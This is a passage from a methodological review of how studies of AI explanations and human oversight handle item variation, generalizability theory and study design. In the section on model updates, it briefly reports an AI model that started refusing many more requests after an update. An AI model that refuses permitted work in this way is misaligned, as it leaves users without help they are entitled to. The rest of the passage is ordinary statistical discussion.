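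A model can fail to converge even when it is not too complex for the data, although Bates and colleagues argue that excess complexity is the usual reason. *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data* (2016) describes a perception study for which the standard software converged only after the analysts removed every random effect except the intercept for people. A Bayesian version, which combines the data with prior assumptions about plausible values, converged with the full set of random effects and showed variation in all of them. The simplified model had therefore probably omitted real variation.

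Barr and colleagues' simulations suggest a better order for removing terms from the model. Removing the correlations, or removing intercepts while keeping slopes, left the false-positive rate at about 6% when the same items appeared in both conditions. The item slope should be among the last terms removed, since it accounts for differences between items in the effect of condition, which can be mistaken for an average effect. These results depend on coding the two conditions as −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives example code with intercepts only, but advises adding slopes when the condition varies within items, unless the model then fails to converge.

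Instead of a mixed-effects model, some analysts use ordinary regression with standard errors that allow for repeated answers from the same person. This again ignores the grouping of answers by item. *Sign-Flipping Score Tests for Fixed Effects in Multivariate Clustered Data* (2026) notes that if people and items both have random slopes, the analyst needs a method that handles both groupings at once.

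No method can estimate variation between items precisely from only a few items. Suppose a study measured the explanation's effect on each item perfectly and found a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from 6 to 29 points with five items, from 7 to 18 with ten, and from 8 to 12 with fifty. Real studies also have noise, which can hide the variation completely. With five items, 100 people per group and a true standard deviation of 5 points, the estimated variance would be zero about a third of the time. The model would then give the same standard error as a model without the slope.

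The test also needs adjusting, because the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors assumes that the standard error is known precisely. If variation between items dominates, that cut-off gives about 12% false positives with five items and 8% with ten. Corrections such as Satterthwaite's method raise the cut-off to allow for this, but software for logistic models usually omits them. Below about ten items, a random slope depends so heavily on assumptions that the data give little support to a claim about items in general.

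### Matching and counterbalancing

People who disagree about slopes still agree that items should be treated as random, but others question whether this is necessary. In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers (1999) argues that many researchers misunderstood Clark, and defends the by-participant test for studies with matched or counterbalanced items. But counterbalancing does not remove the item-by-condition term, as the previous section explained.

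Matching helps when each condition has its own items. Suppose a researcher compares images on which an AI is right with images on which it is wrong, and pairs them by how well people do unaided. If difficulty varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, ten unmatched items per condition add 2 × 225/10 = 45 squared points to the variance of the comparison. If the difficulties of paired images have a correlation of 0.8, matching reduces this to 9. Matching does not reduce the item-by-condition term, which adds another 10 if its standard deviation is 10 points. Matching therefore removes most of the bias in this example, but the remaining variance is about four times the 4.5 squared points that the by-participant test took into account in the heat-map study. Researchers can match only on features they have measured.

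A blog post, *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, replies more generally that any design that restricts the items also restricts the items to which the result applies. A team could reduce the variation among items by using only moderately difficult X-rays with clear heat maps. The by-participant test would then be closer to correct, but only for a claim about X-rays of that kind.

### How far one study's claim can reach

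Yarkoni, by contrast, points out that researchers also want to generalize over tasks, research sites and much else that their models leave out, and concludes that a large share of published verbal claims in psychology have little statistical support. Each added random factor widens the range of the claim but usually makes the estimate less certain.

The heat-map study used a single AI model, so generalizing its result to other models can add considerable uncertainty. If we assume that the benefit of heat maps varies between AI models with a standard deviation of 5 points, this adds 25 squared points to a variance of about 14. The standard error rises from 3.8 to 6.3 points, and the 95% interval becomes −6 to +18. Yarkoni made a similar calculation for the 31-site experiment on memory for faces and concluded that, even under conservative assumptions, the experiment revealed little about the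 effect in general.

Yarkoni's article drew 38 published commentaries, and the psychologist Daniël Lakens has been one of its firmest critics. Lakens argues that psychologists propose a theory they know is incomplete and test a prediction from it, rather than inferring general theories from their data. In his view, a narrow test can support or undermine the theory, and later studies can show where it fails. He argues that if every study had to allow for every factor that might matter, the uncertainty would be too great for anyone to learn anything. He would add a random factor only where there is good reason to expect it to matter, and he asks for evidence that leaving such factors out has done serious damage.

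Yarkoni replied that anyone who uses inferential statistics cannot avoid induction. A p-value already concerns people outside the sample, so a researcher who reports one is already generalizing and has to decide how far to go. Lakens is right that no study can cover everything, and that Yarkoni's argument alone does not show how often published conclusions are wrong. But Lakens's own criterion favours treating items as random in studies of explanations, because we have good reason to expect the items' effects to differ. Extending narrow claims later also works only if later studies use new items, which almost nobody did in the research on the risky shift. And a hospital deciding whether to buy a heat-map tool needs a prediction about its next patients, whatever philosophy of science the researchers hold.

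### Items that researchers choose by hand

In another commentary on Yarkoni's article, Adam Bear and Jonathan Phillips object that researchers usually pick their items instead of drawing them at random. They argue that the differences between items are therefore systematic, and that treating items as random effects cannot make the results generalize.

Hand-picking items can do more harm than leaving items out of the model. Suppose heat maps have no average effect over all X-rays, but their effect varies between X-rays with a standard deviation of 10 points. A team tries out 30 X-rays and keeps the ten on which the heat map helps most, perhaps because they seem the clearest illustrations. Even with perfect measurement and an unlimited number of participants, the average effect on those ten would be about 11 points. The effects would also vary less, with a standard deviation of about 5 points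 instead of 10, so a model with random slopes would give a standard error of only about 1.7 points. The false effect would then be more than six standard errors from zero.

One reply is that participants are rarely random draws either. Most studies recruit volunteers, and analysts still treat them as random, on the understanding that the result applies to people like them. Items can be treated the same way if the researchers chose them without regard to the effect. The random slope then describes how much results would vary between sets of items that a similar team might choose in a similar way. That is a weaker claim than one about all X-rays, but it is still better than assuming no variation. Studies of AI can often avoid the problem by drawing images or questions at random from a large existing data set, an option many psychologists lack.

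Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis accept that researchers choose items, and propose a better way to choose them. Their paper *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025) describes the usual selection of items in psychology as unsystematic, undocumented and impossible to reproduce. Such selection makes it likely that some items differ between conditions in ways the researchers did not intend. Their procedure, Mix-and-Match, is a reproducible kind of stratified sampling in which researchers divide the possible items into categories and select from each. The paper also provides a form for researchers to disclose how they chose their items.

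Their main aim is internal validity (an effect that arises for the intended reason), so they hold that five to ten items can be more than enough in many situations if researchers choose the items well and check whether the results agree. By contrast, *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations suggesting that studies may need more than 100 items to detect smaller effects.

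These recommendations answer different questions. Five varied items may be enough to show that a heat map works by drawing attention to the right part of the image rather than by making people look for longer, but they are too few to estimate its average effect on future X-rays precisely. Even if the team had drawn the five at random and the heat map had helped on all of them, it could still fail to help on up to 45% of X-rays, by the same calculation that gave 26% for ten. Studies of oversight need internal validity too, but anyone who plans to rely on the method also needs to know its average effect and how often it fails to help.

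### Plotting every item's effect

Simonsohn also objects to reporting only the average, even when it comes from a sophisticated model. The standard error from a mixed-effects model with random slopes accounts for differences between items, but the model's usual output does not show which items differ or suggest why.

A stimulus plot shows the result for each item in both conditions and, beside these results, each item's difference between conditions, sorted from smallest to largest. It also shows how the sorted differences would look if the true effect were the same for every item. That reference line slopes upwards because the observed differences would still vary by chance, and sorting puts them in increasing order. Similarly, if five people each toss 20 fair coins, one of them will usually get more heads than the rest.

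If every X-ray in the heat-map study had a true effect of 6 points, noise would typically spread the ten differences from about −4 to about +16. The observed differences run from −12 to +24. A chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.0002 for such a wide spread, so the effect clearly differs between X-rays.

Simonsohn reanalysed two published studies in this way. One was the study of 20 pairs of short stories, which tested whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing when it was intentional. The averages were 2.55 and 3.20, but only 11 of the 20 pairs showed a significant effect individually. The largest effect came from a story about a man who injured himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. People may have wanted to reveal the intentional injury to get him help rather than to punish him. The smallest effect, which went in the opposite direction,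 came from a story about a woman who had not told her husband about opera tickets, either to surprise him or because she forgot. Neither version involves much wrongdoing. Simonsohn presents these explanations as speculation to test in later studies, but one would not think of them from the averages alone.

In the other study, 105 students chose partners for a task from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. The published paper reported that the pose made no difference to how often students chose Black partners, and the averages were 23% and 22%. But the difference was significant for about half of the individual partners. Students chose one man 47% of the time in a constricted pose and 13% of the time in an expansive one. The average difference, ignoring direction, was 12.7 percentage points for Black partners and 11.0 for White partners, for whom the paper did report an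 effect.

Chance accounts for part of the 12.7 points, because noise inflates an average of absolute differences. If about half of the students saw each partner in each pose, noise alone would produce an average of roughly 6 points. But noise alone should make only about one in 20 of the differences significant, and half of them were. The near-zero average therefore concealed large effects in opposite directions. Simonsohn could not find out why the directions differed, because the authors did not share the photographs. In a study of oversight, a similar average could occur if a critique led people to correct some wrong answers and abandon an equal number of right ones.

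### When items may be fixed

Winter and Grice (2021), in *Independence and generalizability in linguistics*, give the example of a study that compares Chinese and Korean learners of English. The researchers can rightly treat language as a fixed effect if they care only about those two languages.

The case for treating items as fixed is clearest when a study of an AI system covers every item that can occur in deployment. Suppose a bank's AI can give any of 40 standard reasons for refusing a loan, and the bank wants to know whether staff understand them better with an added explanation. If the study tests all 40, there are no other reasons to generalize to, so the by-participant test gives the right standard error for the average over the 40. If it tests a random m of the M reasons, the item-by-condition term, V(item-by-condition)/m, is multiplied by (1 − m/M). That factor is three quarters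 when ten of the 40 are tested and one quarter when 30 are. But if staff see each reason attached to a particular customer's file, the files are items too, and the study can't cover them all because the bank will keep receiving new ones.

Researchers with only two or three items may also do better to treat them as fixed, report each one separately and limit their claims to those items, since a random slope would give a false impression of generality. Some claims can be refuted with a single item. If a debate repeatedly leads people to accept a wrong answer to one question, and new participants make the same mistake, that refutes the claim that debate helps on every question.

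## Generalizability theory: measuring how much people, items and AI models each contribute

Researchers usually fit a mixed-effects model to get the right standard error for one comparison. They can also use its estimates of how much people and items vary to predict how reliable a study with more people, items or AI models would be. Generalizability theory provides the method. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser developed it for psychological and educational measurement, and Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, date its first article to 1963.

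### From one measurement to a universe of them

*Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) gives the example of weighing a person. A particular nurse takes one reading on a particular machine at 11 a.m., but the investigator would usually have accepted a reading by another nurse on another machine an hour later. All the readings the investigator would accept form the *universe of generalization*. The person's average over all of them is the *universe score*, which is what the investigator wants to know. The person is the *object of measurement*, and the nurse, machine and time are *facets*, the sources of variation over which the investigator wants to generalize.

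The investigator chooses the universe. Someone studying how weight changes from hour to hour would still generalize over nurses and machines but not over times, because the study is about the differences between times.

A *generalizability study*, or G study, collects data to estimate the variance components. A *decision study*, or D study, uses those components to estimate how reliable scores would be under a different design. Gleser and colleagues imagined a test publisher running the G study and a college relying on the results to select students.

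Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, works through an invented writing test. Everyone writes essays on the same prompts (set topics), and the same raters mark them all. The G study estimates the variance components for a single mark, and the D study divides each by the number of prompts, raters or both.

| Source of variation | Single mark | Average over 3 prompts and 2 raters |
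|---|---|---|
| Writer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Writer-by-prompt | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Writer-by-rater | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Residual | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Prompt | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Rater | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Prompt-by-rater | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A hard prompt or a harsh rater doesn't change the writers' ranking, because it lowers everyone's marks equally. When the aim is to rank writers, only the writer-by-prompt, writer-by-rater and residual components count as error, and they add up to 0.09. The *relative coefficient* is the variance between writers divided by the sum of that variance and the error, which is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74.

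If the aim is to decide whether a writer reaches a pass mark, hard prompts and harsh raters also add to the error, which rises to 0.12. The *absolute coefficient* is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.12), or 0.68. Both coefficients run from 0 to 1, and researchers often ask for at least 0.8.

Brennan then supposes that the tester cares only about these three prompts. The writer-by-prompt variance no longer counts as error, because skill at these prompts is now part of what the test measures. The coefficients rise to 0.88 and 0.86, although the marks are the same. Treating items as fixed in an explanation study raises the coefficients in the same way.

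### Ranking explanation methods

In a study that compares explanation methods, the object of measurement is the method, and people become a facet like items. Suppose the same n people use every method on the same m X-rays. The relative coefficient is

**V(method) / [V(method) + V(method-by-person)/n + V(method-by-item)/m + V(residual)/(nm)]**

V(method) is the variance in the methods' true average accuracy. V(method-by-person) measures how much the differences in accuracy between methods vary from person to person, and V(method-by-item) measures how much they vary from X-ray to X-ray. V(residual) is the remaining variance, as before.

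This example assumes that V(method) is 0.0025, V(method-by-person) is 0.0025, V(method-by-item) is 0.005 and V(residual) is 0.20. With this V(method), the methods' averages differ with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With this V(method-by-item), the gap between any two methods varies across X-rays with a standard deviation of 10 points, the same spread as in the earlier example of false positives.

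With 100 people and 10 X-rays, the three error terms are 0.000025, 0.0005 and 0.0002. The coefficient is 0.0025/0.003225, or about 0.78, and more than two thirds of the error comes from the X-rays. The table compares this design with two larger ones.

| People | X-rays | Relative coefficient | Pairs of methods in the wrong order | Smallest significant gap | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
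| 100 | 10 | 0.78 | 16% | 7.5 points | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.83 | 14% | 6.3 points | 0.47 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.94 | 8% | 3.6 points | 0.78 |

The share of pairs in the wrong order is calculated on the assumption that the methods' true averages and the errors are both normally distributed. Using ten times as many people barely improves the ranking, and with ten X-rays the coefficient cannot exceed 0.0025/0.0030, or 0.83, however many people take part. Using fifty X-rays with the original 100 people improves the ranking much more and takes half as many answers as the 1,000-person study.

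The absolute coefficient applies when the team wants to state a method's accuracy, for example that people who use it are right 71% of the time. Its error also includes V(person)/n, V(item)/m and a person-by-item term small enough to ignore here. The table uses assumed standard deviations of 10 points among people and 15 points among X-rays. With 100 people and 10 X-rays, the standard error of a single method's accuracy is about 5.5 points.

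A hospital choosing between two heat-map tools needs only relative reliability, but a developer who wants to show that people given a written critique catch at least 95% of an AI's errors needs absolute reliability, which requires many more items.

The formula holds only if the same people use every method, and Gleser and colleagues also assume that the order of measurements makes no difference. But someone who has judged an X-ray with one method may remember it when judging it with the next. The team could avoid this by giving each method its own group of 100 people. This would add V(person)/n to the error and lower the relative coefficient only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75. Giving each method its own ten X-rays would add V(item)/m to the error and lower the coefficient much more, to 0.46.

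### Why the coefficient is not enough

The coefficient depends on how much the methods differ as well as on how precisely the study measures them. Suppose the team compared only closely related heat maps, whose true averages have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 people and 10 X-rays, the relative coefficient would be 0.36 instead of 0.78, even though the error would be the same. Adding a deliberately useless method would raise the coefficient again.

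V(method) is hard to estimate from a few methods, just as variation between items is hard to estimate from a few items. Even if a study measured four methods perfectly and found a standard deviation of 5 points between them, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation would run from about 3 to 19 points. Brennan recommends reporting the error variances alongside any coefficient.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, takes a similar view after analysing 350,000 scores from benchmarks in which one AI model, the judge, marks other AI systems' answers. Anand's main measure is the smallest difference between two systems that the benchmark can detect, which is 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance). The table above uses the same formula for its smallest significant gap. The formula leaves out the variance between systems, which was so uncertain in Anand's data that its interval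 exceeded 100% of the estimate. The interval for the smallest detectable difference was only about 7% either side of the estimate.

A coefficient can be very uncertain even when the data set is very large. For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 60,112 scored answers from six AI models on four safety benchmarks. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work into steps. The analysis treated scaffolds and benchmarks as facets and could include only five of the models. The coefficient for an overall safety score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Dropping one benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, and using the data from before exclusions lowered it to 0. More answers from the same five models would not have solved this, because five models provide little information about how much models in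 general differ.

### The AI model, the prompt and the task as facets

When researchers want to draw conclusions about explanations of AI in general, the AI model behind the explanations, its version, the prompt that produced the explanation, and the task are all facets. A study that uses only one model, like the heat-map study, has one level of the model facet and cannot estimate its variance.

Suppose V(method-by-model) is 0.00125, which means the gap between two methods varies across AI models with a standard deviation of 5 points. With k models, the denominator of the relative coefficient includes an extra term, V(method-by-model)/k. For one model, 100 people and 10 X-rays, this lowers the coefficient from 0.78 to 0.56. With one model, even unlimited people and X-rays could raise it only to 0.67.

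Researchers who test only one model cannot tell a method that works well in general from one that happens to suit that model, so their estimate of V(method) includes V(method-by-model). On average they would calculate a coefficient of about 0.84, when the true coefficient for a claim about AI models in general is 0.56. Spreading the same number of answers over five models would raise the true coefficient to 0.72 and let them estimate V(method-by-model), at least roughly.

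Anand measured the equivalent ceiling for AI judges. With one judge, the coefficient cannot exceed V(system)/[V(system) + V(system-by-judge)], however many questions the systems answer. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, this ceiling was 0.80 for a universe of six current judges and 0.60 when Anand added three more, one of them deliberately weak. The ceiling rose to 0.99 in a test with 11 systems when judges picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. With this method, however, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

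*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompts and items as random but AI models as fixed, because researchers usually choose their judge models deliberately and don't want to generalize to a population of models. Treating the model as fixed is reasonable for a hospital testing the one system it plans to buy. But if a paper concludes that heat maps help people, the model is a random factor under Yarkoni's rule, because the claim isn't limited to the models tested.

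Messing also found that the largest source of variation differs between applications. In ratings of whether AI answers were safe, differences between three AI judges made up 44% of the variance of the average rating, and disagreement about particular items added 17%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions within subject categories made up 72%. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats both models and prompts as facets, using three prompting strategies as a sample of a wider range, and also reports that prompts contributed little.

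A D study can use such estimates to plan how to spend a budget. For the safety ratings, Messing projected that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only 5% more, at 120 times the cost. An explanation study needs its own pilot data, because nothing suggests that the variance components for AI judges also apply to people looking at heat maps.

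### Models that change during or after a study

Even a team that wants conclusions about only one AI model has to account for differences between its versions. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running human uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance. One interviewee described a model that began to refuse many more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. The interviewee said that a three-month study that missed such a change would be "comparing apples and oranges". Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges and classed only this one as specific to systems built on language models.

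If an AI model is updated during a study and some participants use the old version while others use the new one, the treatment is not the same for everyone, and the comparison between groups may be biased. If everyone gets the update at once, the comparison may still be valid, but it describes a changing system over a certain period. Many explanation studies could avoid both problems by showing everyone the same stored AI answers, but a study of live conversation with an assistant could not.

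Stored answers don't help when readers want to know about a newer model after the study is over. One interviewee pointed out that when a reviewer asks for results on another model, the researchers need a new group of participants. Another noted that even the same people would perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with AI. A repeat study with a newer model therefore changes two facets at once, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of users' experience.

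The interviewees' main proposal was that AI companies guarantee access to fixed, clearly labelled versions for the length of a study. This stops the version from changing during the study, but it also means the study includes only one level of the version facet. To estimate how much versions matter, researchers would have to test an old and a new version at the same time on similar people, so companies would need to keep old versions available for longer. The interviews show that updates disrupt studies, but not how often or by how much. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company.

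### Recent uses of the theory on AI systems

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that applies generalizability theory to an experiment on AI explanations. The searches did not cover experiments on oversight, and journals may contain examples that arXiv does not. Without such a study, the components in the worked example remain assumptions. But researchers have applied the theory to AI systems, both as raters and as objects of measurement.

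*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared human and AI raters of essays in Chinese. Thirty students each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained people and seven AI models marked all 120 essays. Students were the object of measurement, and tasks and raters were random facets. For a test with two tasks of each type and two raters, the relative coefficient was 0.81 with human raters and 0.71 with AI raters.

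The variance components help explain the difference. In the AI models' marks for the email replies, the variance between students was 0.35, but the student-by-task variance was 0.43, so a student's standing depended heavily on which email they answered. In the human raters' marks, the variance between students was 0.50 and the student-by-task variance was 0.30. These estimates are rough because there were only two tasks of each type and two human raters.

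Song and colleagues also show how much a hidden facet, in this case the task, can affect reliability estimates. A common check on essay marking is the correlation between two raters' marks on a single task, which treats the task as fixed. For the email replies, this gave a reliability of 0.85 for human raters and 0.65 for AI raters. Treating the task as random lowered these figures to 0.54 and 0.29 on the same data. An explanation study with only one task, such as guessing the AI's answer, can't be corrected this way because it has no second task.

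Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, treats the design of the AI system as a facet. Gui built 24 versions of an automatic essay marker by combining six ways of representing text with four ways of scoring it. All 24 marked two essays by each of 300 candidates, and the absolute coefficient was about 0.76. Gui suggests that prompts and model versions could be facets in the same way. Explanation researchers could also easily create many versions of a heat map, though they would still need people to make judgements using each one.

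*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) separates the contribution of AI models from that of the instruments researchers use to study them. Several research groups have tried to infer AI models' preferences from their answers to prompts, and their findings disagree. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations, using five prompt formats and repeating everything five times. In one format, the models chose between two outcomes. In another, they stated how much of one outcome was worth a given amount of another. Three models gave too many unusable answers, so the analysis covers the other five.

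The object of measurement was each model's profile, meaning how its answers ranked the 15 outcomes. The part of the profile that stayed the same across instruments had a variance of 0.028. The part that changed with the instrument had a variance of 0.196, and the residual was 0.328. With five instruments and five repetitions, the coefficient is

0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196/5 + 0.328/25) ≈ 0.35

With one instrument and one repetition, it is 0.05. Doubling the repetitions from five to ten would raise it from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.52. Leaving out the residual, 88% of the variance that distinguished one model's profile from another's depended on the instrument. In simulated data with no instrument effect, that share was below 37% in 95% of cases, so the result is unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

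Some gaps in Hung's analysis resemble those described above for studies of one AI model. Hung planned to vary the context in which the model worked but used only one, so the contribution of context remains unknown. The estimates for models, instruments and their interaction are zero only because Hung standardized the scores within each combination of model and instrument.

Hung also projects that reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. This assumes that future instruments would resemble random draws from the same universe as the first five. But two of the five gave almost identical results (a correlation of 0.99) and another two were similar (0.86), so the study effectively sampled about three kinds of instrument. The projection is good evidence that one instrument is too few, but the figure of 38 is very uncertain.

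## Reviews of published practice: how many people, how many items, which analysis

A study is at risk of the problems described so far if all participants judge the same few items, the analysis treats those items as fixed, and the conclusion extends to other items. How often this happens depends on how researchers usually design and analyze their studies. Systematic reviews have counted the participants in studies of explanations, but the five discussed here contain very little information about items.

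### How many people

Most papers that propose explanation methods may not test them on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from about a decade. Only 253 mentioned human testing in the title or abstract, and 128 of those reported a test, which is 0.7% of all the papers found. The true share is probably higher, because the search terms included phrases such as "user evaluation" but not "user study". Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which tested their methods on users. Of the 128 papers that reported a test, 13 did not give the number of participants.

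For *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Uwe Peters and Mary Carman searched three databases and found 220 papers published between January 2012 and July 2022 that included user studies. In 194 of them (88.2%), the researchers gave no reason for their sample size, even though a rule of thumb or a limited budget would have counted as one. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 (88.1%) reported no power analysis to support their sample size. Only 11 of the 220 papers described their research as preliminary or exploratory.

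Peters and Carman also checked whether researchers who drew broader conclusions had larger samples. They classed a paper as "unrestricted" if it made at least one claim about people or users in general, and 150 of the 220 papers (68%) did. Among the quantitative papers, the 99 unrestricted ones tended to have larger samples than the other 27, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.061). It became significant when they left out preprints (p = 0.027). The correlation was similar in both analyses (0.17 and 0.21), so the data suggest a weak link rather than none. But even a strong link would do little to support conclusions about other items, since larger samples of participants make false positives about those items more likely.

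The number of participants varies greatly between fields. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 studies from a search of five databases in May 2024. The studies had 34.5 users on average, and 21 of the quantitative ones (51%) had 16 or fewer. Researchers acknowledged the small sample as a limitation in only six of those 21. One reason for the low numbers is that 75 of the 82 studies recruited people with medical training, who are hard to find and expensive. The review also excluded studies whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, so it left out many large online experiments.

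Experiments on reliance, meaning whether people follow an AI's advice when they should, are much larger. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers, found by searching Scopus in mid-2025 and the ACM Digital Library in December 2025. The papers had 309 participants on average, and 20 of the 22 used lay people or online crowd workers.

The small medical studies are likely to miss most real effects, while the large online ones are more likely to mistake an effect specific to their items for a general one. In the earlier example of an explanation with no average effect, the by-participant test with ten shared items gives a false positive about 7% of the time with eight people per group, and about 30% of the time with 309 people split into two groups. However, the small study has a standard error of about 9 points, so it would need a true effect of roughly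 26 points to have 80% power.

### What the reviews recorded about items

*A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023), a review of task complexity, comes closest to counting items. It covers 127 articles from January 2019 to August 2022 in which people made decisions with an AI's help. Among other things, it measures the number of steps a participant had to complete, with each item counting as at least one step. The average was 25.1 steps, excluding outliers of up to 420.

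This measure depends on both the number of items and the number of steps per item. The task with 420 steps consisted of 210 questions. But the measure sets an upper limit on how many items each person judged. About 26% of the tasks had fewer than five steps, so each participant in those tasks judged at most four items. Four tasks had a single step, including one in which participants reacted to a hypothetical scenario where an algorithm had suspended their Facebook account.

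A study can use many more items than each person judges. If 200 people each judge four items, the study may include anywhere from four to 800 distinct items. Salimzadeh and colleagues warn that long tasks tire participants and make their answers worse. Researchers can keep each person's task short and still use many items by giving different people different items.

None of these five reviews coded the number of distinct items, whether all participants judged the same ones, or whether the analysis treated items as random. They therefore can't show how many published studies could be affected by the problem. Other reviews may contain such counts, such as *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (2026), which examines the participants and tasks in reliance experiments. In psycholinguistics, Barr and colleagues classified the random effects in 20 articles from one journal. A similar count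 for explanation studies would mainly require reading their methods sections.

In 72 of the 82 studies in the healthcare review, participants evaluated a system built on a single AI model, so these studies have the same limitation as the heat-map study. Only four papers explicitly compared several explanation methods.

### Two experiments on loan decisions

The table describes two experiments from 2025 whose papers give enough detail to check how the researchers treated items. They show how the problem can arise in carefully planned research, but they are too few to estimate how common such choices are, and they are not a random sample.

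In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), people decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some could explore explanations of the advice on a dashboard, and others through a conversational assistant. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared four styles of explanation and tested whether people who enjoy mental effort use explanations differently.

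| | He and colleagues | Cau and Spano |
|---|---|---|
| People | 306, in 5 groups | 288, in 6 groups |
| Distinct items | 10 | 8 |
| Items per person | The same 10 | The same 8 |
| Items on which the AI was wrong | 3 | 3 |
| How the main analysis treated people | One score per person | Random intercept |
| Item effect | None | None |
| Item slope | None | None |
| People required by the power calculation | 244 | 286 |
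| Did that calculation consider items? | No | No |

Both teams used the same public data set of 614 loan applications and set aside a fifth of it, about 123 applications, for testing the AI. They chose applications from this test set to control how often the AI was right and how confident it was. The test set was large enough that they could have kept that control and still given each participant a different selection.

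The number of items matters even more for conclusions about over-reliance, which means following an AI's wrong advice. Only items on which the AI is wrong can reveal over-reliance, and each experiment had three such items. He and colleagues measured how often people who had first answered correctly kept their answer after receiving wrong advice. The average was 29% with the dashboard and 11% with a large-language-model assistant, and they concluded that the assistant increased over-reliance.

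If we count only the variation between people, that 18-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors from zero. If the true gap also varies between loan applications, the observed gap is only about 2.0 standard errors from zero when the standard deviation of that variation is 10 points, and about 1.3 when it is 20 points. The usual cut-off of 1.96 is also too low with only three items. The assistant may well increase over-reliance in general, but the evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of participants.

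Cau and Spano report that people relied on the AI more when it was highly confident. Each item appeared in only one condition, with four loan applications shown with a high-confidence prediction and four others with a low-confidence one. The two sets also differed in other ways. For example, the AI was right on two of the four high-confidence applications and three of the four low-confidence ones. The analysis adjusted for that difference but could not adjust for unmeasured ones.

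Suppose confidence has no effect, but people's agreement with the AI varies between applications for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 288 people and four applications at each level of confidence, an analysis that ignores differences between applications would find a significant effect about two thirds of the time, even at the 1% threshold that Cau and Spano used. Their conclusion is plausible, because they cite earlier experiments on other tasks in which people trusted a more confident AI more, but their own experiment supports it less than its p-value implies.

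We do not know how much an explanation's effect varies between loan applications, but there is some evidence of why it might. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) began a larger project by asking 20 students to think aloud while guessing an AI's predictions, such as the quality of a wine. One type of explanation used bars to show how strongly each attribute counted for or against a prediction. Students mostly added up the largest bars and considered the small ones only when the total was close to zero. This is easy when one bar dominates and hard when the bars nearly cancel out, so the same explanation could help a lot on one item and little on another.

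### Power calculations that count only people

Both teams used G\*Power, a free program that calculates how many participants a study needs. For a comparison of four groups, He and colleagues entered a significance threshold of 0.0125 to allow for testing several hypotheses, a desired power of 80%, and the program's default medium value for the expected effect size. The program calculated that they needed 244 people. The team later added the group with the language-model assistant.

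The program doesn't take the number of items, or how much the effect varies between them, as an input. The same inputs therefore give the same answer whether each person judged one loan application or a thousand. The number of items matters only indirectly, because the program measures the effect relative to how much people's scores differ. More items make each person's score less noisy, so a gain of 5 percentage points becomes a larger effect on this scale. The default effect size doesn't reflect even this, because it is the same for any number of items.

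This calculation can be far too optimistic for a claim that goes beyond the ten loan applications in the study. People's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 points, and each group had about 61 people. If we count only the variation between people, a comparison of two groups at the usual 5% threshold has 80% power to detect a difference of 5.6 points. The table shows the power to detect the same difference if the effect also varies between applications, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The figures are normal approximations and, as before, slightly too high.

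| People per group | Loan applications | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 10 | 32% |
| 122 | 10 | 36% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 42% |
| 61 | 20 | 46% |

Using ten more applications would therefore help more than recruiting any number of extra people. The 46% is also conservative, because it doesn't account for each person's score becoming more precise as they judge more applications.

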